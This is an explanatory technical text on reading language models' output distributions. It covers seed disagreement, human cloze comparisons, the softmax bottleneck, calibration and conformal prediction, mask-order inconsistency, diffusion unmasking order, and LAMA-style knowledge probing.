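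At the end of training, the Pythia models agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as articles and pronouns. On infrequent words they were further apart than before training, when every output was close to uniform. Fehlauer and colleagues also tested the MultiBERTs on masked tokens. These models have no saved versions between the start and step 20,000, so the early stages are missing, but in the later stages they grew apart and then slowly converged in a similar way. Some disagreement about nouns and names is therefore normal, and the disagreement on one sentence needs to be compared with that on similar sentences whose answers the models clearly know.

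A single bad training run can also inflate the disagreement. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared nine random starts of the 410-million-parameter Pythia and found that two, numbers 3 and 4, ended up far from the rest. Both had sudden jumps in loss during training. Number 3 was among the five that Fehlauer and colleagues used, so part of the disagreement they measured at that size may come from one faulty model. With 25 models, researchers can easily leave each one out in turn and see whether the result changes.

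A larger model can reveal facts that a whole group of small models missed. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable* takes tokens on which a small next-word model is uncertain and runs the same text through a large one. If the large model is confident, the small model's uncertainty counts as epistemic. If both are uncertain, the paper calls the uncertainty "aleatoric-like" rather than aleatoric, since the large model may be missing the fact too.

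### Comparing with human answers

People's answers give a more direct estimate of how many words fit. The largest English collection used here is *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts* (Peelle, Miller and colleagues, 2020). About 300 native speakers filled in the last word of sentences eight to ten words long, and each sentence received at least 100 usable answers. A word's human cloze probability is the share of people who gave that word.

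| Sentence | Most common answers | Entropy | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| He hated bees and feared encountering a ___ | hive 0.43, swarm 0.19, bee 0.09, nest 0.08 | 2.66 bits | 6.3 |
| The baby's face puckered when she ate something ___ | sour 0.94, salty 0.01, bitter 0.01 | 0.48 bits | 1.4 |

If a model has about six effective choices for the first sentence, its predictions are as spread out as people's answers were. The same spread on the second sentence would need another explanation, because nearly everyone wrote "sour".

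*Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) compared these answers with the output of RoBERTa and two next-word models, GPT-2 and Pythia. All three usually gave people's answers too little probability, in most cases by several orders of magnitude. They also often ranked the words in the wrong order. For the bees, RoBERTa's top five were "swarm", "bee", "hive", "sting" and "spider", a sensible list, though people's most common answer, "hive", came third. The 160-million-parameter Pythia put people's most common answer first only 28% of the time.

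Some of RoBERTa's shortfall could come from the test format. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) tested RoBERTa on the same sentences by adding a mask to the end of each unfinished one, and noted that this differs slightly from how RoBERTa was trained. The apple proverb showed how much a missing full stop can matter, at least in BERT. Jacobs and colleagues noted that their figures for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were much lower than those in other work, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

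Jacobs and Grobol (2026) give a more precise figure for a larger next-word model in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*. Words chosen by about 75% of people received a probability of about 0.25 from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The model's probabilities matched people's choices reasonably well for words that almost nobody or almost everybody chose, but poorly for words in between. The study scored only the first token of each answer, but this can't explain the shortfall, because the first token of a word is at least as probable as the whole word.

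The two tasks differ in an important way because Peelle's participants knew they were writing the last word of a sentence, whereas a next-word model can continue with "a new ..." or "a black ...". Jacobs and Grobol therefore also renormalised the model's probabilities over the words that people had given. The model still gave most of those words too little probability, though it may have given slightly too much to the most common ones. A masked model with a full stop after the blank avoids this mismatch between the tasks, so it suits the comparison better.

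#### How precise the human figures are

Nair and Oh point out that human samples are too small to measure rare words. If a word has a true probability of 0.005, there is a 61% chance that none of 100 people will give it. Its human cloze probability is then zero, and any probability that the model gives it looks like excess spread.

Nair and Oh tested how much this matters using reading times, since people generally read predictable words faster. GPT-2's probabilities predicted reading times better than human answers did on four of six measures. But GPT-2 lost its overall advantage when they estimated its probabilities from a sample of its words, drawing only as many as there were human answers for each sentence.

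This is a good reply to claims about the tail of the curve, but it doesn't explain the result at 75%. With 100 answers, the standard error of a share of 0.75 is about 0.04, so chance can't turn 0.25 into 0.75. Entropy does depend on the tail, so a fairer comparison would draw 100 words from the model as well. The entropy of a hundred answers can't exceed 6.6 bits even if they are all different, while that of BERT's full distribution can reach 14.9.

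Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, accounted for sampling noise by comparing people's answers with each other as well as with models' predictions. They used 2,687 unfinished passages, each continued by about 40 people, and measured the difference between two distributions as the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. Two halves of the human answers differed by 0.42 on average, which shows how noisy such small samples are. GPT-2 differed from people by 0.64, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM by 0.61 and ChatGPT by 0.76. Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60% of GPT-2's distributions with human ones to bring its difference down to the human level. GPT-2 did worst where people's answers varied most, so a model's flat curves are a particularly poor guide to which words people would choose.

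#### Why people and text differ

Even a perfect language model wouldn't necessarily match people. Its training loss rewards matching the frequencies in its training text, while Peelle's participants were asked to type "the first word that enters your mind". Jacobs and Grobol compared people's answers and the model's predictions with Wikipedia text using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Scores based on five-word sequences in Wikipedia had a correlation of only 0.177 with people's answers, but 0.483 with the model's predictions. The frequencies of single words had a correlation of 0.007 with people's answers. These figures probably understate the link between people and text, because Wikipedia is an imperfect stand-in for the training text and most five-word sequences are rare. They still make it risky to treat every departure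 from human answers as a gap in what the model has learned.

The spread of human answers also depends on how they are collected. In the *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, a collection of 619 German sentences, the entropy of the answers averaged 0.31 bits higher when people heard the sentences than when they read them. Many people would also have to guess at "Vänern is the largest lake in ___", and their guesses would be poor evidence of how many answers are right. Human answers are most useful for sentences like the one about the baby, which need only everyday knowledge.

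### Synonyms and spelling variants

A curve can look flat because several tokens express the same answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* while studying multiple-choice questions. If "computer" and "PC" are both right, they split the probability, and a wrong answer with only one common name may get a higher probability than either.

Suppose a model completes "She fell asleep on the ___." with "couch" 0.30, "sofa" 0.30, "chair" 0.20 and "bench" 0.20. The entropy is 1.97 bits, or 3.9 effective choices. Counting the synonyms "couch" and "sofa" as one answer gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, with an entropy of 1.37 bits, or 2.6 effective choices. The entropy falls by 0.6 bits, which is the pair's combined probability (0.60) times the entropy of the choice between the two words (1 bit, because they are equally likely). Merging synonyms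 therefore lowers the entropy most when they have a high combined probability and are about equally likely.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows when synonyms can be ignored. Suppose a test accepts only "sofa" and "chair", which have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20. If all other words together had less than 0.10, the gap between the two, crediting their probability to "sofa" or "chair" could not change the order. Here the other words have 0.50, so crediting them could change it.

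Deciding which answers to merge takes judgement. Peelle and colleagues merged "bee hive", "beehive" and "behive" by hand but kept "hive" separate. Automatic grouping is quicker but cruder. Ilia and Aziz grouped words with similar meanings and found much the same gap between models and people as before, so synonyms don't explain most of it. But when Nair and Oh grouped GPT-2's vocabulary in a similar way, so that words like "couch" and "sofa" could share one probability, the model's predictions of reading times got worse, which suggests that the difference between synonyms can be worth keeping. Whether to merge them depends on whether the question is about the choice of word or of meaning, and it is best to report the curve both ways.

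### When the output layer can't express two favourites

The last cause of a misleading curve is in the output layer. This layer stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. To score a token, it multiplies each number in the token's vector by the matching number in the vector that represents the context, then adds up the products. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, proved that this design limits the distributions a model can produce.

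Their argument uses a table of true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. If the model uses vectors of d numbers, each row of its scores is a mixture of the same d patterns, and the softmax only adds a constant to each row. If the true table has a rank above d + 1, meaning it needs more than d + 1 patterns, the model must get at least one context wrong. Yang and colleagues expected real language to need far more than a few hundred patterns, but they couldn't prove it because nobody has the true table. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) treats the limit as current. It is less clear how much the limit matters in practice, and *On the SoftMax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models* disputes the assumption that models with higher-rank tables perform better.

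Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, showed which distributions are affected. Their example is a sentence about a jester who has to choose between bowing first to a woman and bowing first to a king. It ends "the jester decided on the ___". The curve should have two favourites, "woman" and "king". But the vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" tend to form a parallelogram, because the step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen". In a simplified version with two numbers per word, the corners could be

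- man (0, 0) and woman (1, 0)
- king (0, 1) and queen (1, 1).

"King" and "woman" are at opposite corners. A context vector (a, b) gives "man" a score of 0, "woman" a, "king" b and "queen" a + b. Raising both "woman" and "king" raises "queen" even more:

| Context vector | king | woman | queen | man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.002 |
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
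| (−3, 3) | 0.91 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

No other choice of a and b helps. The scores of "king" and "woman" always add up to the same total as those of "queen" and "man", and since the softmax turns sums of scores into products of probabilities,

p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man).

If "king" and "woman" had 0.4 each, the left side would be 0.16. This distribution is impossible because the remaining 0.2 gives a product of at most 0.01 on the right. Two equally likely words at opposite corners can have at most 0.25 each, and at that limit the other two words also have 0.25 each. Even if the model has represented the context perfectly, it can produce only a flat curve over four words or a peak on one of them.

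Real parallelograms are only approximate, so the limit is looser in practice. In Chang and McCallum's worked example, the corners miss an exact parallelogram by a vector of length 0.01, and the context vector has a length of at most 20. The two sums of scores can then differ by up to 0.2, so the two products can differ by a factor of up to 1.22, still far too little for two clear favourites. BERT also adds a fixed number to each token's score, which multiplies one side of the equation by a constant. That constant is the same in every sentence, so it can't favour "king" and "woman" in one context and "queen" and "man" in another.

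Chang and McCallum trained GPT-2 further on sentences of this kind. In one, someone has visited Paris and Germany and prefers one of them, and the sentence ends "which is ___". GPT-2 gave "Paris" a probability of 0.89, "France" 0.05 and "Germany" 0.03. A version that combined several softmaxes, each with its own context vector, gave "Paris" 0.54, "Germany" 0.39 and "France" 0.06. The ordinary output layer produced a false peak here, so the bottleneck can make a curve too sharp as well as too smooth.

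Given this geometry, words at neighbouring corners should cause much less trouble. In the simplified version, the vector (0, 3) gives "king" and "queen" 0.48 each. Chang and McCallum's results fit this. Using several softmaxes lowered perplexity (2 raised to the average loss in bits, so lower is better) from 2.30 to 1.74 on word pairs from opposite corners, but only from 2.11 to 1.92 on neighbouring pairs.

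The same change helped BERT less than GPT-2 on ordinary text. On Wikipedia, it lowered the smaller BERT's perplexity from 5.87 to 5.82 and the smallest GPT-2's from 24.1 to 23.5. Chang and McCallum attribute the difference to BERT reading the words on both sides of the blank, which leaves fewer cases with two separate favourites. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the problem persists in the larger GPT-3.5, and gives the example "My favorite actor is Ryan ___", where the separate favourites include "Reynolds" and "Gosling".

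Rewording the sentence is a better check for this error than comparing models trained from different random starts. That comparison is unlikely to reveal the error, because models trained on the same text tend to learn similar parallelograms and may all produce the same wrong curve. If a model gives "king" a high probability when the jester clearly prefers the king, and "woman" a high probability when the jester prefers the woman, it can express each answer separately. If the probability of "queen" or "man" then rises when the wording leaves both answers open, the output layer is a likely cause.

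## Checking whether a high probability means a correct answer

Measuring how often a model is right when it gives a word a probability of 0.9 takes many predictions with known answers, because its top word in any one sentence is either right or wrong.

In tests on ordinary text, a prediction usually counts as correct if the top token matches the one in the original text. A sensible synonym is therefore marked wrong, and a false statement is marked correct if the original text made it. Tests on facts check the answer against a database instead.

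### Calibration and its error measure

A model is calibrated if, for any probability q, a fraction q of the predictions it gives that probability are right. Its probabilities don't have to be high. If "sick" appears in a context seven times out of ten, a model that always gives it 0.7 there is calibrated for that prediction.

A reliability diagram groups predictions into bins by their top probability, then plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average top probability. The model is well calibrated where points fall on the diagonal, overconfident where they fall below it, and underconfident where they fall above it.

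The expected calibration error turns the diagram into one number:

error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where the sum runs over the bins, nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, and N is the total. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, use ten bins of equal width.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with probability 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 with probability 0.5, of which 50 are right. The gap between probability and accuracy is 0.2 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. The diagram should accompany this average because the average alone doesn't show that one bin is badly overconfident and the other is perfectly calibrated.

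Some equal-width bins can also contain only a few predictions, which then determine the height of the bin's point. The adaptive calibration error avoids this by putting the same number of predictions in every bin.

### What a good average can hide

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions at a probability of 0.9 and gets 900 right, so its calibration error is zero. Of the 1,000 predictions, 900 complete common phrases and 100 name birthplaces. If the model gets 860 of the phrases right (about 96%), it gets only 40 of the birthplaces right. A birthplace predicted at 0.9 is then more likely to be wrong than right, even though the model is perfectly calibrated on the whole set. Models may also be overconfident on negated sentences, since some peaks remain after "not" is inserted.

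A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 54% of the time and gives its top word a probability of 0.54 in every sentence has no calibration error, but readers can't use its probabilities to tell which answers to trust.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In the example with 200 predictions, the group at 0.9 scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Any set of answers at 0.5 confidence also scores 0.25, whether the answers are right or wrong, so the group at 0.9 scores no better than the group at 0.5.

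All these measures use only the top probability, so they don't test whether words given a probability of 0.05 are right 5% of the time. In 2024, Wagner and colleagues knew of no study that had tested a language model's whole distribution this way.

### Measurements on ordinary text

He and colleagues tested the smaller RoBERTa on mask filling itself, using seven collections of text. With 15% of tokens selected, the error ranged from 0.027 on a set of sentence pairs to 0.075 on tweets. It was 0.039 on Wikipedia articles, a kind of text RoBERTa had seen in training. With half the tokens selected, the range rose only to 0.043 to 0.101.

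These are small errors for a choice among tens of thousands of tokens. But the test followed BERT's training procedure, so about a tenth of the selected tokens presumably stayed visible, and those are easy to get right with high confidence. Ordinary text is also full of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which are often easy to predict. The result is good evidence about RoBERTa's probabilities on average text, but much weaker evidence about a high probability for a rare name.

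Many published calibration figures for BERT and RoBERTa come from fine-tuned classifiers that choose among a few labels. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) reports a calibration error of 0.031 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa that judged whether two questions meant the same, and 0.096 when the same model judged pairs of tweets. These figures don't directly measure the calibration of a distribution over the vocabulary.

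Fine-tuning can also make confidence meaningless on unfamiliar input. He et al. trained RoBERTa on the same question task and then gave it Wikipedia text, for which the task makes no sense. After three passes through the training data, the model's average confidence on that text had risen to nearly 100%. They found that adjusting the temperature could not fix this.

### Measurements on facts and on a newer encoder

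A high probability is a much less reliable sign of a correct answer when models are tested on facts. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, 2026) tested masked and next-word models on 7,731 facts from the database Wikidata. For each fact, they wrote one sentence per candidate answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They masked the tokens of each sentence one at a time, using Kauf and Ivanova's method for split words, and added up the log probabilities. They then applied a softmax to the candidates' totals to get a confidence for each answer.

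The table gives the share of correct answers and the adaptive calibration error for three kinds of confidence. The last row is for a next-word model with about the same accuracy as ModernBERT-large.

| Model | Correct | Top probability | Gap between top two | Average over five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.1% | 0.454 | 0.295 | 0.218 |
| RoBERTa-large | 21.1% | 0.441 | 0.291 | 0.144 |
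| ModernBERT-base | 16.8% | 0.462 | 0.303 | 0.143 |
| ModernBERT-large | 22.0% | 0.400 | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 21.6% | 0.247 | 0.118 | 0.083 |

If ModernBERT-large was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.62 for answers that were right 22% of the time. Its newer design and training brought only a small improvement over BERT and RoBERTa on a single wording. The multilingual XLM-RoBERTa did worst, with errors of 0.585 and 0.559 for its two sizes.

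Using the gap between the top two candidates lowered the error for every model in the table, and averaging over five wordings of the same fact usually lowered it further. To average, Kissling and colleagues added the confidences from the wordings that led to the chosen answer and divided by five, so an answer that wins in three wordings with a confidence of 0.9 each gets 0.54. Counting only how many wordings agreed was a poor substitute. For ModernBERT-large, it gave a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than always assigning a confidence of 0.5, whereas the averaged confidence gave 0.151.

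Part of the overconfidence probably comes from the scoring method. Kissling and colleagues also suspect this, because adding up separate masked predictions doesn't produce a true probability for a sentence. The total can exaggerate a preference by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose that, with a person's name visible, the model favors one of two equally common cities by 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If its predictions are consistent, it also gives the name four times as much probability when that city is visible as when the other one is. The sentence's total includes both predictions, so the preference becomes 16 to 1, or 0.94.

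An error of 0.04 on ordinary text and one of 0.40 on facts are compatible because the tests use different texts and different measures of confidence. One measure is the raw probability at a mask, and the other comes from a forced choice among candidates. Kissling and colleagues caution that their values are unlikely to apply directly to settings without a fixed list of answers. Neither test measures how often a prediction with a raw probability of 0.9 after "was born in" is correct.

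It is safest to measure calibration on the same kind of sentences as those being studied. A hundred predictions with probabilities near 0.9 are enough to estimate their accuracy with a standard error of about 0.03, so an overconfidence of 0.2 would be easy to detect.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of words instead of one word with a probability. It guarantees how often the set will contain the right word, even if the model's own probabilities are badly calibrated. The method has four steps:

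1. Collect sentences like those of interest, mask one word in each, and record the probability the model gives to the original word.
2. Choose how often the sets should contain the right word, such as 80% of the time.
3. Sort the n recorded probabilities from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − 0.80) × (n + 1), rounded down, as the cut-off.
4. For a new sentence, keep every token whose probability is at least as high as the cut-off.

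Suppose nine sentences give probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.001. The position is 0.20 × 10 = 2, so the cut-off is the second lowest value, 0.03. For the apple proverb with its full stop, the set would be "tree", "ground" and "sky", because the next most likely word, "table", has a probability of 0.018, which is below the cut-off.

The guarantee comes from ranking the probabilities of the right words in all ten sentences. If the new sentence is of the same kind as the other nine, its right word's probability is equally likely to take any of the ten places. The set misses that word only when its probability is one of the lowest two, which happens 20% of the time. This holds even if words given a probability of 0.9 are not right 90% of the time, whereas the 90% count relies on the model's probabilities being accurate.

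Dey, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Conformal prediction for text infilling and part-of-speech prediction*, applied the method to BERT and the Brown Corpus, a collection of about 57,000 English sentences. They masked one random word per sentence, set the cut-off with about 1,300 sentences and tested it on 1,000 others. The results are averages over five random splits:

| Intended coverage | Sets with the right word | Average number of words |
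|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.8% | 176.77 |
| 90% | 89.8% | 43.62 |
| 80% | 79.4% | 6.96 |
| 75% | 73.9% | 3.65 |

BERT's top word matched the original 54.2% of the time. Sets of three or four words included the original about 74% of the time, but raising that rate from 90% to 95% took another 133 words on average. So in a substantial minority of sentences, the original word was far down BERT's list. Many of those words may have been reasonable but unexpected choices by the writer, so the large sets don't only measure what BERT hasn't learned.

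Dey and colleagues also found that the original word tended to get either a very high or a very low probability. They attribute this to the model putting nearly all the probability on one word, sometimes the wrong one. That is plausible, but a flat distribution also gives the original word a low probability, so their histogram can't show how many of the low probabilities came from sharp peaks on a wrong word.

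Like average calibration, the guarantee holds only on average across sentences of the kind used to set the cut-off. Sets meant to contain the correct word 95% of the time can therefore contain it far less often for birthplaces, if those are a small part of the sample. A confidently wrong model can also produce a small set that leaves out the correct word.

The guarantee doesn't hold when the new sentences differ from those used to set the cut-off. Dey and colleagues tried their 75% sets on a talk by Michelle Obama in which speech-recognition software had missed some words. One gap covered two neighbouring words, "followed them", but every sentence used to set the cut-off had a single mask. The set for "followed" was "been", "become" and "loved", and the set for "them" also lacked the right word. When they masked only one of the two words at a time, both sets contained the right word.

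### Filling two masks in either order

The comparison from the "San Francisco" example can be made without knowing the correct answers. It checks whether two masked words have the same joint probability whichever one is filled first, as they should.

Masked models can fail this test because they supply more probabilities than are needed to determine one distribution, so the probabilities can contradict each other. Young and colleagues show this by counting. For example, with a vocabulary of two words, there are four possible two-word texts. Their probabilities must sum to 1, so three numbers determine the whole distribution. A next-word model supplies three: one for the first word, and one for the second word after each possible first word. A masked model supplies six. Four come from masking one word at a time, because each position has a prediction for each possible neighbour, and two come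 from masking both words.

For a vocabulary of V words and texts of L words, a coherent distribution over texts has Vᴸ − 1 free numbers, while the predictions with a single mask have L × (Vᴸ − Vᴸ⁻¹), almost L times as many when the vocabulary is large. Predictions derived from the true distribution would all be consistent with one another, but masked training doesn't force a model's predictions to be.

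Wagner and colleagues ran the two-order test on seven masked models and on eleven left-to-right text generators, which they prompted to fill gaps. They took word pairs from Wikipedia and from about 2,000 news articles. For RoBERTa, this gave more than 200,000 pairs from Wikipedia and 85,000 from the news articles. They calculated the difference in log-probability between the two orders for each pair, then tested whether the differences were centred on zero.

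All seven masked models failed on both sources, but their median differences were close to zero, and with so many pairs even a slight bias is statistically significant. The wide spread around the median matters more when reading a single curve, because it means the two orders often disagreed about individual pairs even though neither was consistently higher. Two of the left-to-right models passed on the news articles, but passing only means that the differences balanced out. Results on Wikipedia and the new articles were similar, so having seen a text in training appears to improve consistency only slightly, if at all.

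The order that did better also tended to be the one with the flatter distribution when only one word was masked, and the sharper distribution when both were. Wagner and colleagues infer that the same model can be overconfident with one number of masks and underconfident with another. A calibration curve measured with one mask therefore doesn't show how well calibrated the model is with two.

A probability of 0.9 on "Francisco" is better read as an estimate for one particular pattern of masks than as the model's degree of belief in that word. Beliefs in the usual probabilistic sense must fit together into one distribution, and a masked model's outputs don't. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) states more strictly that a masked model doesn't define an explicit distribution over whole sentences.

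Such an estimate can still be useful. The discrepancy that Young and colleagues measured, a factor of about 2.2, would matter little when one word has 100 times the probability of another, but it could reverse a ranking of 0.30 over 0.20. Removing the contradictions can also improve the predictions. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* describes a joint distribution built to closely match a model's single-mask predictions, and the predictions derived from it occasionally had lower perplexity than the originals. But a consistent model can still be wrong, because it can give the same wrong probability in both orders.

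### Filling the most confident position first

In masked diffusion models, confidence affects what text the model generates. Jiang and Park (2026), in *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, distinguish using confidence to judge whether the finished answer is right from using it to choose which masks to fill next. A common rule fills every position whose top probability exceeds a threshold, or only the position with the highest top probability if none does. Each filled token then becomes context for the rest, so an early mistake can lead to others.

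Filling several masks at once can give a wrong answer even when the probabilities for each mask are correct. In the earlier example with New York and Los Angeles, drawing the two words independently from their correct distributions gives "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* (Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2024) shows that Transformers, the type of network used here, have this limit whenever they fill masks in parallel. The paper also reports that parallel filling works well for translation, where the original sentence leaves fewer options.

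Filling one mask at a time avoids that problem, but the order still matters. Kim and No compared the most-confident-first rule with random order and with orders taken from known solution methods. The known method for addition works from right to left, and the one for mazes eliminates dead ends before marking the path. In Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, the method finishes one equation before starting the next. For Sudoku, the order comes from a solving program. In every case the model itself predicted what to write, and only the order changed.

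| Task | Most confident first | Known method's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Addition with a run of 28 nines | 91.5% | 100% | 48.5% |
| Maze, corridor of at least 30 cells | 98.8% | 95.0% | – |
| Maze, corridor of at least 60 cells | 93.0% | 100% | – |
| Countdown | 53.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Sudoku | 62.9% | 58.1% | 56.5% |

The addition results are for LLaDA, and the other results are for small models trained for each task. "A run of 28 nines" means 28 neighbouring columns in which the digits add up to nine. The Sudoku figures are the percentage of blank cells filled correctly, and the rest are the percentage of complete answers that are correct.

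Confidence worked better than random order in all four comparisons, and better than the known method on Countdown, Sudoku and the mazes with shorter corridors. On the hardest 1% of Sudoku puzzles, though, it did no better than random order (35.7% against 37.0%). In an easier puzzle, a cell with only one possible digit is likely to get a sharp peak, and filling it narrows the choices elsewhere.

Addition shows why a high probability doesn't always mean a correct answer. A carry can affect a distant digit only if every column in between adds up to nine. With random digits, one column in ten does, so the chance of w such columns in a row is 10⁻ʷ. A model that uses only the three columns to the right can determine the carry in all but about one case in 1,000. It can therefore learn to be very confident without learning to follow a long run of nines.

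LLaDA's failures fit this account. In 15 of its 17 wrong answers to sums with a run of 28, the digit just to the left of the run was wrong. LLaDA gave those wrong digits an average probability of 0.96 and wrote them while, on average, 51% of the digits in the run were still masked. Its perfect score when working from right to left shows that it could do each step of the calculation, but its confidence didn't reflect that the information it needed was still missing.

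Kim and No then tested two training methods that favour confident predictions. PUMA trains the model on partly filled answers in which the positions where the model is most confident are filled first. PAPL gives more weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. After ordinary training with random masks, a small addition model made errors in 0.8% of sums with runs of at least 28. The error rate rose to 9.2% with PUMA and 97.4% with PAPL, though both models still solved 99.9% of ordinary sums.

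The PUMA model often wrote the digit to the left of a run before any digit in the run. It did this 751 times in the test, each time using a guess based only on the column's own two digits. The guess, and therefore the digit, was right 441 times and wrong 310 times. Writing the digits from right to left restored the PUMA model's accuracy to 100%, but the PAPL model reached only 3%, so changing the order doesn't always undo the effect of such training. On Sudoku, by contrast, PUMA raised accuracy from 62.9% to 75.3%.

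Rewriting the lowest-confidence tokens afterwards didn't reliably help, since many of the wrong digits had high probabilities. A check that used more compute nearly restored the PUMA model's accuracy. It masked each of the 33 digits of the finished answer in turn and compared the digit with the model's new prediction, made with the rest of the answer visible.

Jiang and Park address overconfidence by averaging the probabilities from several slightly altered copies of a model's weights, then filling the positions where the averaged distribution has the lowest entropy. When the copies disagree about a position, the average is flatter, so that position is filled later. On code, mathematics, planning and molecule design, this lowered the calibration error of finished answers without reducing accuracy. The method should help less with errors like those in long additions, because copies that all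 follow the same local rule will produce the same wrong digit.

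## Separating knowledge of the subject from the pull of the sentence

A model can give the right word a high probability without using the subject of the sentence. In "Dante was born in ___", Dante is the subject and "was born in ___" is the frame. The frame makes some cities likely whoever the subject is. LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts and the first large test of factual knowledge in masked models, counted a right answer as knowledge whether it came from the subject or the frame.

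### The LAMA probe

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* counts a model as knowing that Dante was born in Florence if it can predict "Florence" at the blank in a sentence that expresses the fact. Its benchmark, LAMA, has about 51,000 facts. Two-thirds of them come from T-REx, which covers 41 relations such as place of birth and official language. The researchers wrote one sentence frame for each T-REx relation and filled it with each of that relation's subjects. The main score is the share of facts for which the model ranks the right word first. The table compares BERT-large with a guesser that gives every subject the most common answer for its relation.

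| Facts | Number | BERT-large | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, all | 34,039 | 32.3% | 22.0% |
| T-REx, each answer fits one subject (capitals) | 937 | 74.5% | 1.8% |
| T-REx, many subjects share an answer | 20,006 | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| T-REx, a subject can have several answers | 13,096 | 24.3% | 22.0% |
| Birthplaces, birth dates, places of death | 5,527 | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| Common sense ("Ravens can ___") | 11,458 | 19.2% | 4.8% |

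These scores impressed people in 2019. A program that extracted facts from the Wikipedia sentences that stated them, with generous help matching names, got 33.8% on T-REx. BERT-large's ten most probable words included the right one about 60% of the time, and its top answer was more often right when that answer's probability was high.

But the guesser, which ignores the subject, got about two-thirds of BERT's T-REx score. BERT also did better on answers that its training text mentioned often, while mentions of the subject made no such difference. We would expect this if many answers came from the frame. The paper warned that BERT might have learned only which words tend to occur together.

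### Evenly spread answers

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested BERT-large on WIKI-UNI, a set of 70,000 facts in which all the answers to a given relation are equally common. To build it, they drew up to 50,000 facts from Wikidata for each of LAMA's 41 relations and counted how often each answer occurred. They then dropped every answer that occurred less often than the median and cut the others down to the median. For example, if the median for birthplaces was 20, they kept 20 of the births in a city with 400 and none in a city with 5.

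| | LAMA (T-REx) | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five most common true answers | 48.03% | 7.78% |
| Facts covered by BERT-large's five most common predictions | 57.93% | 52.18% |
| BERT-large's precision | 30.36% | 16.47% |

The true answers were far more varied in WIKI-UNI, but BERT's predictions hardly changed. Its most common prediction for a relation covered 27% of the facts on average, although no single answer could be correct for more than about 1.7%. For more than half of the relations, its predictions on the two sets had a correlation above 0.8. RoBERTa-large behaved much the same way, and its precision fell from 23.65% to 13.59%.

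Cao and colleagues then masked the subject as well, as in "___ was born in ___", and recorded the distribution at the second blank. In more than half of the relations, it correlated above 0.6 with BERT's predictions for the full sentences in WIKI-UNI. They call this "guided guessing", in which the sentence frame supplies the likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice. The correlation was lower mainly where the subject showed what type of answer was needed.

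They conclude that masked models are not reliable sources of facts, and a precision of 16% supports that. The models may still have learned something about the subjects. A model that ignored the subject could get at most 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, so the subject must have influenced most of BERT's correct answers there. BERT's lead over the best fixed guess was also larger on WIKI-UNI (15 points) than on LAMA (8 points). The drop from 30% to 16% may be partly because LAMA's facts all appear in Wikipedia, while a random draw from Wikidata probably includes more obscure subjects.

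These correlations describe a whole relation at a time. They can't show whether the subject mattered in one particular sentence.

### Masking the subject in a single sentence

The same idea works for one sentence. We run it with the subject in place and again with the subject masked, then compare the probabilities of the answer:

effect of the subject = log₂ [ p(answer, with the subject) / p(answer, with the subject masked) ].

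Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Sentence | Rome | London |
|---|---|---|
| ___ was born in ___. | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Enrico Fermi was born in ___. | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Effect of the subject | 3.9 bits | 0 bits |

Restoring "Enrico Fermi" makes "Rome" 15 times as likely, a base-2 log ratio of 3.9. "London" stays at 0.06, so the frame accounts for all of its probability. Seen alone, the second row could be misread as evidence that the model had linked Fermi with London.

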